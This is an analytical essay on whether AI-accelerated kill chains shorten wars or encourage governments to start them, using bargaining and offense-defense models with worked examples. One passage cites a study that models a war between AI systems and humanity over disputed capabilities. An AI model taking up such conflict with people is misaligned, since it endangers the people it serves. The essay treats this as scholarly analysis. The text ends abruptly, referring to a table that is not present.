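# Would Decisive AI Military Speed Shorten Wars or Make Them More Likely to Start?

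## What the claim says and what would have to be true

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, suggest targets, draft plans and steer some weapons. AI military speed means the time AI can save in each of these jobs between detecting something and acting on it. It matters most in the kill chain, the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result.

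Some officers, officials and technologists argue that a force made much faster than its enemy by AI would win quickly, and that quick victories would spare the world long wars. Others fear that leaders will start more wars if they expect to win them fast. Both camps can be right, because the first claim is about duration (how long a war lasts once it has started) and the second is about onset (whether a war starts). Harm is a separate quantity, since a short war can kill more people than a long one.

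### The claim at its strongest

Suppose one side can find, choose and strike targets in minutes while the other needs hours. The fast side destroys missile launchers, radars and command posts before their crews can use them. The slow side's orders are out of date by the time it issues them, its forces can no longer coordinate, and its government accepts terms within weeks. Fewer people die than in years of attrition. Other governments conclude that they would fare no better and settle their disputes without fighting. Speed would then be decisive in the full sense of settling the political dispute on the winner's terms, beyond winning battles.

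Different people argue for different parts of this claim. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, ordered an "AI-first" force in the strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told commanders to manage "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables", and judged the risks of moving too slowly greater than those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers intend. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in the department's press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, that "Speed defines victory in the AI era". Both men were talking mainly about how fast the Pentagon adopts new software, not how fast it fights.

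During the 2026 war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, said AI was helping leaders make combat decisions "faster than the enemy can react" and cutting work that took hours or days to seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). He added that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

The "hyperwar" writers go further. John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur, used the word in 2017 for conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" (quoted by the American Security Project). In *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, Husain (2021) predicted that a small force of drones under AI control could always outmanoeuvre a much larger conventional force at the critical points, and that a slower enemy would find it impossible "to contend or respond".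 The military historian James Lacey goes furthest. In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) predicted that if artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at every cognitive task) is achieved, AI will entirely control at least the decisive early engagements of wars after 2030, and any military that insists on keeping humans in the loop will lose.

Chinese officers make a similar case for "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI runs through sensing, command and weapons. The Washington Times (2019) reported that Li Minghai of China's National Defense University called AI a key "war-winning mechanism". The Iran war strengthened this belief in both countries. In an interview covered in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, described the war as the first large combat operation that AI really drove. Palantir sells the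 targeting software in question, but China's military newspaper, which has no such commercial interest, also described the war as a "turning point", according to Liu in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*.

Most of these people promise victory, but few promise peace. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, came close at a Washington conference, where he hoped that well-executed technology would bring "both less war and also less civilian casualties", as Breaking Defense reported in *Can tech reduce civilian deaths in conflict?* (2024). He also said that someone would have to come up with rules. At the same conference Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed that processing data faster than the enemy could be decisive, but rejected the idea that technology could make war painless. Even Allen and Husain, who are among the keenest advocates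 of speed, acknowledged in a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute a worry that war may become more likely once the losses are machines.

### Boyd's loop

Much of this thinking goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who flew in the Korean War. American F-86 pilots there beat the MiG-15, although the MiG climbed and turned better and had stronger guns. One reason, according to the Hudson Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Future Warfare*, was that the F-86 pilot could see in every direction and so grasped the situation sooner. Boyd later generalised the lesson into a cycle called the OODA loop, in which a combatant observes what is happening, orients (works out what it means, in the light of training and experience), decides, and acts. The action changes what there is to observe, and the cycle starts again. A pilot's speed matters relative to the opponent's. If one pilot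 completes the loop in two seconds and the other in five, the faster pilot has already begun the next manoeuvre by the time the slower one responds to the last.

AI can be used at several points in the loop. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, distinguish decision-support software from AI inside weapons. Decision-support software helps with observing and orienting by combining raw intelligence into a picture of the situation, and with deciding by ranking courses of action. An autonomous weapon can complete the loop by carrying out the strike. Wood and colleagues warn that a criticism of one kind of system may not apply to another, and the same is true of praise.

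Boyd's idea has already been tried once across a whole army, with disappointing results. In 1998 Arthur Cebrowski of the US Navy proposed "network-centric warfare", modelled on Wal-Mart's use of live sales data. Connecting every unit was supposed to let forces decide faster than the enemy and win overwhelmingly. According to the Hudson Institute article, American headquarters in Afghanistan and Iraq collected more reports than they could process, many of them duplicate, ambiguous or contradictory. Advocates of AI can fairly reply that the new software processes such reports well. This accounts for the overload at headquarters, but it does not explain why the wars went on for so long.

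### Four steps from speed to peace

Getting from a faster loop to fewer and shorter wars takes four steps, and each can fail on its own:

1. AI shortens the kill chain.
2. A shorter kill chain wins battles.
3. Won battles end the war.
4. The prospect of quick defeat deters governments from fighting at all.

There is good evidence that AI shortens the kill chain. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Palantir's Maven Smart System to do with 20 people the targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. That hundredfold saving in labour saves time only where a shortage of analysts was the bottleneck. More directly, The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports that AI cut the delay in getting intelligence to American cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. How far such gains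 hold up in use can be checked in the wars in Iran, Gaza and Ukraine.

The retired colonel John Antal told a US Senate forum on AI that "Winning time wins battle." But Antal (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Accelerating Tempo of War*, also quotes the Army's definition of tempo, which measures speed "with respect to the enemy". If both sides buy similar software, both get faster and neither may gain much. Husain's list of countries working on military drones includes Turkey, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea. Whether speed wins battles also depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning how far technology, geography and doctrine favour the attacker over the defender when each side's forces are held fixed. Speed need not favour the attacker. For example, Antal credits AI with the success of Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down incoming rockets.

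Winning battles ends a war only if the loser prefers the terms on offer to fighting on. Allen expected the effect to be psychological, with racing through the loop bringing the opponent to "moral collapse", according to the summary of a talk by Allen and Husain (2021) in *AI Will Change War*. Some beaten governments do collapse, but others disperse their forces, wait, and look for allies. In an essay for Brookings, Michael O'Hanlon draws on the record of how wars end, and of wars that people expected to be short, to warn that a partial lead in AI will not make quick victory predictable.

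AI speed could make wars rarer by strengthening deterrence, but Chinese writers disagree about whether it would. Jia and Wang (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (roughly, "The effect of AI technology on the form of war and its strategic significance"), argue that AI speeds up Boyd's loop and strengthens the conventional deterrence of great powers without disturbing nuclear deterrence, and so helps to preserve a fragile balance. A commentator in PLA Daily (2020), the Chinese military's newspaper, argued instead that when AI shortens one side's decisions, the other has less time to respond and the temptation to strike first rises sharply. Some Chinese writers surveyed in CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* also expect whoever moves first to have a greater advantage.

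That temptation can produce two kinds of war. A preemptive war is an attack on an enemy that seems about to attack, while a preventive war is an attack on an enemy that seems likely to grow stronger, even if it isn't about to attack. AI speed could make either more likely. Short warning times encourage preemption, and a lead in AI that looks temporary gives the country that holds it a reason to attack before rivals catch up.

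A further difficulty with deterrence is that the prospect of a quick victory with few losses frightens the likely loser but also attracts the likely winner. The loser may concede more, but the winner may also demand more. Speed alone does not determine whether they can still bargain their way to a settlement that both prefer to fighting.

### Four kinds of speed

"Speed" has at least four meanings in this debate. Speed of decision is how quickly people and software choose an action. Speed of weapons is how quickly the missile, aircraft or drone carries it out. Speed of a campaign is how long a force takes to reach its military objectives. Speed of political settlement is how long the parties take to stop fighting on terms that last.

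A gain in one kind of speed carries over only partly to the next. Imagine a strike that takes ten hours, with six for analysis and approval and four for the aircraft to reach the target. If AI cuts the six hours to seconds, the decision is thousands of times faster, but the strike still takes four hours, so the kill chain is only two and a half times faster. Autonomous weapons can save more time because they don't have to wait for an operator or a radio link, but they still have to travel to the target.

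The gap between a campaign and a settlement is wider. Cooper told the US Senate that American forces had achieved their military objectives in Iran "in less than 40 days", the Department of War reported. Those objectives concerned missiles, ships and arms factories, and a government can lose all of these without agreeing to anything. Faster decisions may even make a settlement harder to reach, because they leave political leaders fewer opportunities to halt the fighting. Annett (2026) writes in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that decision-based AI systems "compress opportunities for political intervention".

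China's PLA Daily (2021) roughly estimated how long one OODA loop took in five wars. Comparing those estimates here with the length of each war shows that the speed of decision is only loosely connected to the speed of settlement.

| War | One loop | Length of the war |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | about 3 days | about 6 weeks |
| Kosovo, 1999 | about 3 hours | 11 weeks |
| Afghanistan, from 2001 | 19 minutes | nearly 20 years |
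| Iraq, from 2003 | 10 minutes | nearly 9 years |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | almost real time | about 6 weeks |

The wars with the slowest and fastest loops lasted equally long, and the two longest wars had loops of intermediate speed. These wars show that an army can run a ten-minute loop for years without getting a settlement. Even the short war in Nagorno-Karabakh left enough unsettled for Azerbaijan to attack again in 2023. But the five wars differ too much in their aims and opponents to show that speed lengthens war, or that it has no effect on length.

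### Counting the harm

Judging the claim as a whole requires weighing milder wars against more frequent ones. The expected harm from war in a given year is the chance that a war starts that year times the average harm per war. For example, if the chance is 2% and the average harm is 100, in any unit that counts victims on all sides, expected harm is 2. If AI speed halves the harm per war to 50 and the chance stays at 2%, expected harm falls to 1. If the chance rises to 4%, expected harm returns to 2. Above 4%, expected harm is higher than before, even though each war is milder.

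This assumes that every fast war goes equally well. A fast war might instead do harm of 20 if it stays short and 200 if it turns long. If all of them stayed short, the yearly chance of war could rise to 10% before speed did net harm. If a quarter turned long, the average harm would be 65 (three quarters of 20 plus a quarter of 200), and the gain would disappear once the chance of war reached about 3.1%. At 44%, the average is back to about 100, and any rise in the chance of war is a net loss. If even one fast war in a hundred went nuclear and did harm of 10,000, that alone would add about 100 to the average.

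All these numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. The chance of war also depends on how much harm leaders expect, because those who expect a mild war are readier to start one. They respond to the harm they expect for their own side, while the sum counts the harm that everyone actually suffers. Harm is also easier to observe than the chance of war. Anyone can count the days of a campaign soon after it ends. But a yearly chance of 2% means one war in 50 years on average, and 4% means one in 25, so the chance could double and a generation might pass before anyone could tell.

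## How a quick, cheap war changes the bargaining before it

Leaders who expect a war to do little damage may be more willing to start one, but the other side can usually offer them a deal they would prefer. If both governments agreed in advance to the terms a war would produce, they would get the same result without losing lives and money in the fighting. So anyone who thinks AI speed will make wars rarer or more common has to explain how it affects the chance of reaching that agreement.

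The standard way to think about this bargaining comes from the American political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asked why self-interested governments that know war is costly still sometimes fight. His answer starts from a model simple enough to work through by hand.

### The room for a deal

Two governments, A and B, are in dispute over something worth 1 in total, such as a territory, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A has a probability p of winning all of it, and otherwise B wins all of it. War costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, in the same units as the stake, so on average it is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A does better by settling if it gets more than p − cA, and B does better if it gets more than 1 − p − cB, which leaves A less than p + cB. Any settlement that gives A between p − cA and p + cB is therefore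 better than war for both sides. This bargaining range has a width of cA + cB, so it exists whenever war costs either side anything.

Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, and the damage from fighting would equal 0.15 of the disputed stake for each side. Both sides would then prefer war less than any settlement that gives A between 0.45 and 0.75 of the stake. If AI makes the war quicker and cuts the damage to 0.05 each, the range shrinks to a third of its width, between 0.55 and 0.65. A settlement that gives A 0.6 would still be better than war for both sides, even if the damage were only 0.01 each.

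How heavy these losses seem depends on what is at stake. Ten thousand deaths are a heavy loss for a fishing ground but may seem a light one for national survival. AI could therefore reduce the losses relative to the stakes in two ways. In *The More Dismal Science*, a response paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, Lindsay (2024) pointed out that AI may raise the stakes of some disputes as well as reduce the losses from fighting. Taiwan, for example, may matter more to the United States because the chipmaker TSMC is key to the AI supply chain.

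The width of the range depends on both sides' combined costs. If AI cuts A's cost to 0.05 but A's faster strikes raise B's cost to 0.25, the range runs from 0.55 to 0.85, as wide as it was at the start. It narrows most when war becomes less harmful to both sides. This complicates the argument that speed spares lives, because the more lives AI spares in war, the less room it leaves for a peaceful settlement.

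### What makes a cheap war dangerous

A narrow range does no harm as long as both governments can find a settlement inside it and trust each other to keep it. Disagreement about who would win can make the range disappear. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.70, while B puts A's chance at 0.55. A insists on at least 0.70 − cA, and B will give up no more than 0.55 + cB. If war costs each side 0.15, A insists on at least 0.55 and B will give up as much as 0.70, so they can still make a deal. If it costs each side 0.05, A insists on at least 0.65 and B will give up no more than 0.60, so no settlement satisfies both.

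| Cost of war to each side | A's share if both put A's chance at 0.60 | A's share if A says 0.70 and B says 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.55 to 0.70 |
| 0.075 | 0.525 to 0.675 | 0.625 exactly |
| 0.05 | 0.55 to 0.65 | no deal |

A deal is still possible if the gap between the two estimates (here 0.15) is smaller than the two sides' costs of war added together. These costs act as a margin for error. Two governments that expect a ruinous war can misjudge each other badly and still prefer to settle, but if war would be cheap, a small misjudgement is enough to start one. A cheap war is therefore dangerous only in combination with a misjudgement, because without one the governments don't need the margin.

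A smaller margin can also leave no workable settlement when the stakes are hard to divide. Suppose the only workable settlements give A either 0.5 or 0.7 of the territory, because a mountain range leaves no sensible border in between. Both settlements lie inside the bargaining range when war costs each side 0.15, but neither does when it costs each side 0.05. Fearon thought that indivisible stakes were rare, since governments can add money or concessions on other matters, but politics often rules such compromises out. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon notes that doubtless no one thought of having the candidates take turns.

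Low costs of war can also combine with a commitment problem, in which a deal better than war exists but one side cannot trust the other to keep it. The temptation to strike first and the fear of a rising rival both create such problems. Fearon showed that lower costs for the attacker narrow the range of deals both sides prefer to war but give neither side a new reason to break one, so they do not create a commitment problem.

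The model treats each state as a single decision-maker, which hides two complications. Leaders bargain based on the losses they expect, so a government that wrongly expects a quick victory will act as though its losses would be small, and discover the actual losses later. Some leaders also gain from a war while soldiers and civilians bear the losses. Fearon thought this was important in practice but left it out of the model. AI changes the calculation less for these leaders because they already had little to lose from war.

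### Concessions without fighting

Advocates of AI speed promise a better chance of winning as well as a cheaper war. Suppose AI raises A's chance from 0.6 to 0.8, and both governments know it. If war costs each side 0.05, the bargaining range moves up to between 0.75 and 0.85. If A currently holds 0.6 of the territory, B is better off handing over another 0.15, or slightly more, than fighting. Within the model, this argument for peace through superiority is correct. Lindsay agrees that, other things being equal, a rational government facing an AI-enabled military should be more willing to make concessions, which makes war less likely and successful coercion more likely.

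In *War Is in the Error Term*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke (1999) imagined poker players who hold the same cards in every round. They soon learn one another's hands, and the players with bad cards stop betting, so the players with good cards win very little. If an official also burned some of everyone's money after each round, much as war destroys wealth, the players would want to settle right away. Similarly, when both sides can see a military advantage, they account for it in the terms of the settlement, so it gives them no reason to fight.

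A visible lead in AI would therefore not cause a war by itself. B would lose territory or influence, but that would harm it less than losing both a war and the territory. Whether A would later demand more is a commitment problem.

Lindsay describes another drawback of threatening an opponent with machines alone. Coercion works partly by showing that a government will accept losses. A government that sends only machines might be using the best weapon available, or it might be unwilling to risk its soldiers, and the opponent cannot tell which. The opponent may then test the government's resolve by attacking people instead of machines. Lindsay cites research finding that militants under drone attack tended to carry out more terrorist attacks against civilians.

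That evidence concerns militant groups, and governments have more to lose. If A can bomb B at almost no loss to itself, A needs little resolve to carry out the threat, so B should still believe that the bombing will come. But B can reasonably doubt whether A would continue once its losses mounted. Drones have not prevented heavy losses in Ukraine, where, as Lindsay notes, both sides have used them in a war of attrition. A government that expects to survive the first weeks therefore has some reason to refuse terms, even if it believes everything its opponent claims about AI.

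### Advantages that disappear when shown

B will concede only if it knows about A's advantage, but A may be unable to reveal that advantage without weakening it. Lindsay observes that many plans for military AI depend on speed, stealth, manoeuvre and surprise. If A convinced B that such an advantage existed, B could take countermeasures. Suppose A's software can find B's mobile missile launchers from a pattern in their radio traffic. If A explains this during negotiations, B will change the pattern.

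Suppose A's chance of winning has risen to 0.8, but A keeps the reason secret and B still puts it at 0.6. If war would cost each side 0.15, A insists on at least 0.65 of what is in dispute and B will concede up to 0.75, so they can settle. If war would cost each side only 0.05, A insists on at least 0.75 and B will concede no more than 0.65, so they can't. The secret advantage leads to war only because the war is also cheap. AI speed could plausibly produce both a secret advantage and a cheap war, whereas the argument for peace through superiority depends on the advantage being public.

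Political scientists call what A knows here private information, meaning something one side knows about its own strength or resolve that the other does not. Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. The two empires were competing over Korea and Manchuria, and Japan repeatedly offered compromises. The Tsar and his advisers did not want a war in Asia, which they saw as a costly diversion from more important places. But they, like most European observers, were almost certain that Russia would win one, and they conceded little. At the imperial council that decided on war on 4 February 1904, the Japanese chief of staff put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately.

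The Japanese based their estimate on things the Russians did not know. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's. Its leaders also knew how much a decade of reform, training and investment had improved an army that had seen little fighting. If they could have shared this knowledge, the Russians might have offered more, and almost all historians who have studied the case closely agree that Japan would have compromised. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia counter the plan. Japan opened the war with a surprise attack on the Russian fleet at Port Arthur and won the following year.

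The Japanese chief of staff was far from sure of winning. Governments can disagree in this way without both being confident, as long as their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1. If the Russians put Japan's chance at 0.1 (an invented figure, but consistent with their mood), their estimate was 0.4 below the Japanese one, and the costs of even a very expensive war would not have offset that difference. The case therefore supports the point about secrecy better than the point about cheapness. Another possible explanation is that many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt, and some of them might have dismissed good evidence even if Japan had supplied it.

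AI advantages are probably even harder to communicate than Japan's were. B can count A's tanks and launchers from orbit, but it can't see how good A's software is. Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between AI systems and humanity in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, and argues that the two sides would probably disagree about who would win, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. They are just as hard to measure when the AI belongs to a rival army.

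A's own statements about its strength will not help much either. Governments want good terms as well as peace, so a weak government has good reason to claim to be strong. Fearon showed that the other side should ignore an announcement that a government can make without risk or sacrifice. To be believed, A has to do something that a weaker or less determined government would hesitate to do, such as mobilising troops, and this can itself lead to war. Mobilising also gives away surprise, which may be most of the advantage A gets from its speed.

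A state may find it easier to show what its military AI can achieve than to show how it works. American commanders publicised their use of AI in Iran during the war, and other governments could watch the results without learning how the software worked. This is some evidence against the strict claim that a state cannot prove its advantage without revealing its methods. But a stronger country can learn only a little about its own prospects from success against Iran, and a state has to fight a war to give this kind of demonstration. Fearon warned that a rising state may seek out a conflict to prove that it is stronger than others realise.

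### Whether AI forecasts would bring the estimates together

If differences between governments' estimates make war more likely, better forecasting might help prevent it. Fearon lists three ways governments can come to different estimates. Emotion may bias them, as when leaders believe their own rhetoric about their soldiers' courage. War may be so complicated that competent analysts draw different conclusions from the same facts. Or each government may have private information.

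AI could reduce disagreements about how a war would go that come from bias and complexity. Two governments that ran similar models on the same satellite images and economic data would probably get similar answers, and regimental pride would not bias the models unless they had learned it in training. But each government would also give its own model secret information, and a better model might extract more from those secrets and push the estimates further apart. The two sides could not resolve this simply by exchanging forecasts, because each would publish a forecast only if it made that side look strong, and the other would know that.

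Forecasts that bring the two sides' estimates closer together may still not prevent a war. For the governments to reach a deal, the gap between their estimates has to be smaller than the combined cost of fighting, and AI may reduce that cost too. Suppose AI cuts the gap from 0.15 to 0.08. If war costs each side 0.05, or 0.10 combined, the governments can now make the deal that they missed before. If AI also cuts the cost to 0.03 each, or 0.06 combined, they miss it again.

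Gartzke argues that even better data cannot make wars fully predictable. Two sides can account for anything they both observe when they negotiate a settlement, so the wars that still happen must come from things they could not observe. Analysts may become good at identifying pairs of countries close to war, but they will predict which of those pairs will fight little better than chance. On this view, AI forecasting could make wars rarer, but the remaining ones would still come as a surprise. The argument depends on uncertainty being the main cause of war. Gartzke treats commitment problems as a rare exception, which many scholars would dispute.

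How much governments trust AI may matter as much as how good it is. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes three stages in how people judge a military technology. In a "hype period", people believe it works better than it does. Then accidents and disappointments produce a "trust gap", in which the technology has improved but people rate it too low. In the American Civil War, for example, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though better breech-loaders and repeaters were available. Finally, experience brings calibration, when people's beliefs match the technology's performance. Horowitz considers the hype period the most dangerous, and cites research showing that overconfidence makes war and miscalculation more likely.

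Horowitz is writing about nuclear stability, but the stages fit the bargaining model well. Hype is most dangerous when only one side believes it. Suppose A overrates its own AI and puts its chance of winning at 0.70 instead of 0.60. If B believes the same hype, B will also put A's chance at 0.70 and offer more, which concedes too much but avoids war. If B doubts all military AI, including A's, it may put A's chance at 0.55, which produces the gap in the running example.

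Distrust of military AI can make war less likely or more likely. A government that underrates its own AI will concede more than it needs to, which favours peace, while one that underrates its opponent's AI will concede too little. Rivals that adopt AI at different times, and have different accidents with it, could easily trust it to different degrees when a crisis comes.

Armies would also find calibration hard to reach before a war. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that AI does well in business because companies have plenty of data, repeated practice and a clear idea of what they want. War is rare and unpredictable, and the enemy tries to make it even less predictable. In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas made a similar objection to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for shooting down Soviet missiles. Parnas wrote that the programmers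 would have to guess the characteristics of enemy weapons and decoys, and could never test the system under realistic conditions before it had to work.

Lindsay adds that military services and contractors have reasons to oversell AI, and that most policymakers and outsiders find their claims hard to check. A government may therefore overestimate its own strength, even apart from any secrecy about the enemy's.

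Some of Lindsay's scepticism is out of date. Lindsay joked that machine-speed warfare would forever remain a decade off, but AI has since advanced enormously and armies have used it to speed up targeting in wars. Good targeting does not imply good forecasting of wars, however. Targeting software can get feedback from every strike, whereas a forecast of how a war with one particular rival would end may get feedback only once in a generation, when it is too late to bargain.

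### Whether rational governments can both be optimistic

So far each government has relied only on its own estimate. A careful government would also ask why its opponent is willing to fight. If B is ready for war, B may know something A doesn't, and A should lower its estimate. Political scientists have argued for years about whether this reasoning rules out wars caused by mutual optimism, where each side expects more from fighting than the other is willing to offer.

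Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argued that it does, using a dice game as an illustration. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own. They can bet on who rolled higher, but only if both agree, and each pays a small fee to play. Suppose both plan to bet with a 4 or more, which looks like a good roll. Then a 4 can never win, so neither should bet with a 4. If both bet only with a 5 or a 6, a 5 can never win either. If both bet only with a 6, they always tie and lose the fee, so neither bets at all.

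The fee in the dice game can be as small as one likes. If crises work the same way, any positive cost is enough to stop two rational governments from fighting out of optimism, so the low cost of an AI-enabled war does not threaten peace in this way.

The result depends on the game's rules, under which war happens only if both sides choose it, and either side can still settle when the other stands firm. Fey and Ramsay adopted these rules to separate optimism from other causes of war, and did not claim that all crises follow them.

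In 2011 Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that the rules assume the conclusion, because they let one side impose peace on an opponent that would do better by fighting. They showed that if a government content with the current division can always stop a war by reopening talks, it never has to concede anything, and its opponent can only accept the existing terms or talk forever. Real governments in the opponent's position sometimes attack.

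Their own model lets the discontented side choose to fight, and it shows how the losses from war matter. In the running example, A holds a third of the territory and wants more. A knows whether it is strong, with a 0.70 chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 0.55 chance. B doesn't know which, and must make a single offer that A will either accept or reject by going to war. A large offer satisfies A in either case. A small offer satisfies A only if it is weak, but in that case B gives up less territory.

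B will risk the lower offer if it thinks the probability that A is strong is below a certain threshold. That threshold is the difference between A's two possible chances of winning, divided by the sum of that difference and both sides' costs. With costs of 0.15 each, it is 0.15 divided by 0.45, or one third. With costs of 0.05 each, it is 0.15 divided by 0.25, or three fifths. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be strong or weak. If war is expensive, B makes the generous offer of 0.55, which guarantees peace. If war is cheap, B offers only 0.50, because it keeps 0.375 on average by gambling and would keep 0.35 by being generous. The probability of war rises from zero to one half, although B has learned nothing new about A and has made no mistake in its reasoning.

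Lower costs thus make war possible here even though there is always a settlement that both sides prefer. B knows that a generous enough offer would secure one, but decides to offer less and risk war. Because the threshold for taking that risk depends on the sum of both sides' costs, B may take it more readily even if AI has lowered only A's costs.

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, answered that in models where either side can start a war, war can occur without mutual optimism, and mutual optimism doesn't always lead to war. They concluded that mutual optimism is not a valid explanation of war. Slantchev and Tarar's simplest model does rely on a special case, since only B is uncertain about its opponent's strength. But that part of the dispute is about whether to call the cause "mutual optimism". For the question of how cheap wars affect bargaining, it matters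 more that hidden strength can lead rational governments to fight, and that in Slantchev and Tarar's model a lower cost of war makes risking one more attractive.

Fey and Ramsay's reassuring result depends on each side seeing that the other is willing to fight while there is still time to settle. A slow mobilisation can provide that time, although in July 1914 it was not enough. A force that relies on speed and surprise leaves very little. B may learn how confident A was only when the first missiles arrive, after A has already chosen war for both of them.

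## How an advantage for attackers affects the number and length of wars

A government has reason to build a force for speed and surprise if it expects to do better by attacking than by waiting to be attacked. That expectation depends partly on the offense-defense balance. If AI speed shifts the balance towards attackers, wars may become more common but shorter, so total harm could rise or fall.

The American political scientist Robert Jervis made the classic case in 1978 that an advantage for attackers causes war. When attackers have the advantage, ambitious governments expect conquest to succeed. Governments that don't want to expand have more to fear, because the weapons a neighbour buys to protect itself could also be used to invade. They arm in response, which alarms the neighbour, and in a crisis each side would rather attack than defend. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*,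 Van Evera later listed ten ways easy conquest leads to war, and tested them on Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States. Conquest is almost never easier than defence, so by "offense dominant" Van Evera meant only that conquest is easier than usual.

Jervis also expected wars in such a world to be "both frequent and short", as Fearon noted in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997). Jervis thought that where striking first gives an advantage, victory would be "relatively quick, bloodless, and decisive". Advocates of AI speed predict much the same kind of war, but they rarely add that wars would be more frequent.

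### Weighing frequent wars against short ones

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe model both effects together in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. Two equal states each receive resources worth 1 every year and spend an amount a on arms. In peace, they split a disputed stake, γ, evenly. If they fight, the loser disappears and gets nothing more. The winner takes the whole stake, no longer needs arms, and from the following year also holds the loser's territory, which it values at μ. It also loses c every year, forever, because of the war. Both states value each year at a fraction δ (the discount factor) of the year before.

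Peace is then worth (1 − a + γ/2)/(1 − δ) to each state. An attack that succeeds with probability p is worth 1 − a + pw/(1 − δ), where w = γ − c + δ(1 + μ) combines all the winner's gains and losses. Peace can last only if it is worth at least as much as attacking a neighbour that stays peaceful.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, each state spends 0.1 on arms, the stake is 0.4 and the loser's territory is worth 0.5. Peace is then worth 1.1/0.1, or 11. If the war costs 0.3 a year, which adds up to three years of a state's resources, w is 1.45 and an attack with a chance p of winning is worth 0.9 + 14.5p. Attacking is therefore better than peace if the chance of winning is above about 70%. If the war costs 0.1 a year, w is 1.65 and the threshold falls to about 61%.

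What happens next depends on whether a state that expects war would rather attack or defend. This gives four scenarios:

| | Attacking a peaceful neighbour pays | Attacking a peaceful neighbour does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers have the advantage** | Offensive War: both attack | Security Dilemma: peace can last, but each attacks if it expects the other to |
| **Defenders have the advantage** | Rope-a-Dope: one attacks, though each would rather defend | Stable Deterrence: neither attacks |

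Bressler and colleagues describe the balance between attack and defense with a number, m, which is how many times larger than the attacker's forces the defender's must be to give it an even chance of winning. With equal forces, the attacker wins with probability m/(m + 1), which is 67% if m is 2. In the example, a war cost of 0.3 then puts the two states in the Security Dilemma, because an unprovoked attack would need a 70% chance of winning to be worthwhile. If the cost falls to 0.1 and m stays the same, 67% is enough, and the states are in Offensive War, where peace is impossible.

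Rope-a-Dope is named after Muhammad Ali's tactic of letting George Foreman tire himself out by punching. In Rope-a-Dope, a state attacks at poor odds because victory is worth so much more than peace. This can't happen in the example, where a state would need a 58% chance of winning to attack even if war cost nothing. But if the loser's territory were worth as much as the winner's own and war cost 0.1, a 48% chance would be enough.

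If war is destructive enough, even certain victory is worse than peace. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition, and it holds when c exceeds γ/2 + δ(μ + a), which is 0.74 in the example. Above that value, neither state attacks, however strongly the balance favours attackers. They suggest that nuclear weapons may already meet this condition in much of the world, which would be good news if AI-enabled weapons turn out to favour attack. The protection would weaken if new technology, such as effective missile defence, made nuclear retaliation less damaging.

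### Why the middle is worst

So far each state's arms have stayed at 0.1. When Bressler and colleagues let the states choose how much to arm, each needs enough arms to make attacking it unprofitable, and that amount grows as attack becomes easier. Deterrence costs steadily more until the states can no longer afford it, and then they fight.

Once war is unavoidable in the model, a further advantage for attackers does some good, partly because it reduces spending on arms. The size of an army matters less when the outcome depends mostly on who attacks. Each side's spending is proportional to m/(m + 1)², which is highest when neither attack nor defence has the advantage. At 3 to 1 in favour of attackers, spending is three quarters of the peak, and at 10 to 1 it is a third. The effect is weak for patient governments, which will spend almost anything to win a prize that lasts forever. With the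 numbers above and a war cost of 0.3, both states would put all their resources into arms until the attackers' advantage passed about 12 to 1.

Napoleon's campaigns are the paper's main illustration. In 1805 he marched on Austria with the 210,000 men he had at hand and took Vienna in just over two months. The next year he invaded Prussia with 160,000 men and reached Berlin in 19 days. Russia was harder to attack because it was vast and its farmland was too poor to feed an invading army. Before invading it in 1812, he spent months assembling 685,000 men, most of whom died, deserted or were captured.

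The other reason is that wars get shorter. Bressler and colleagues treat a war as a series of operations that each cost k. Each operation ends either in victory for one side or in a stalemate, which leads to another operation. They set the chance of stalemate at 1/(m + 1), so on average a war takes (m + 1)/m operations and costs k(m + 1)/m. (This fraction is upside down in one of the paper's equations but correct in the appendix.) The table applies this to the earlier example, with arms still at 0.1 and each operation costing 0.15.

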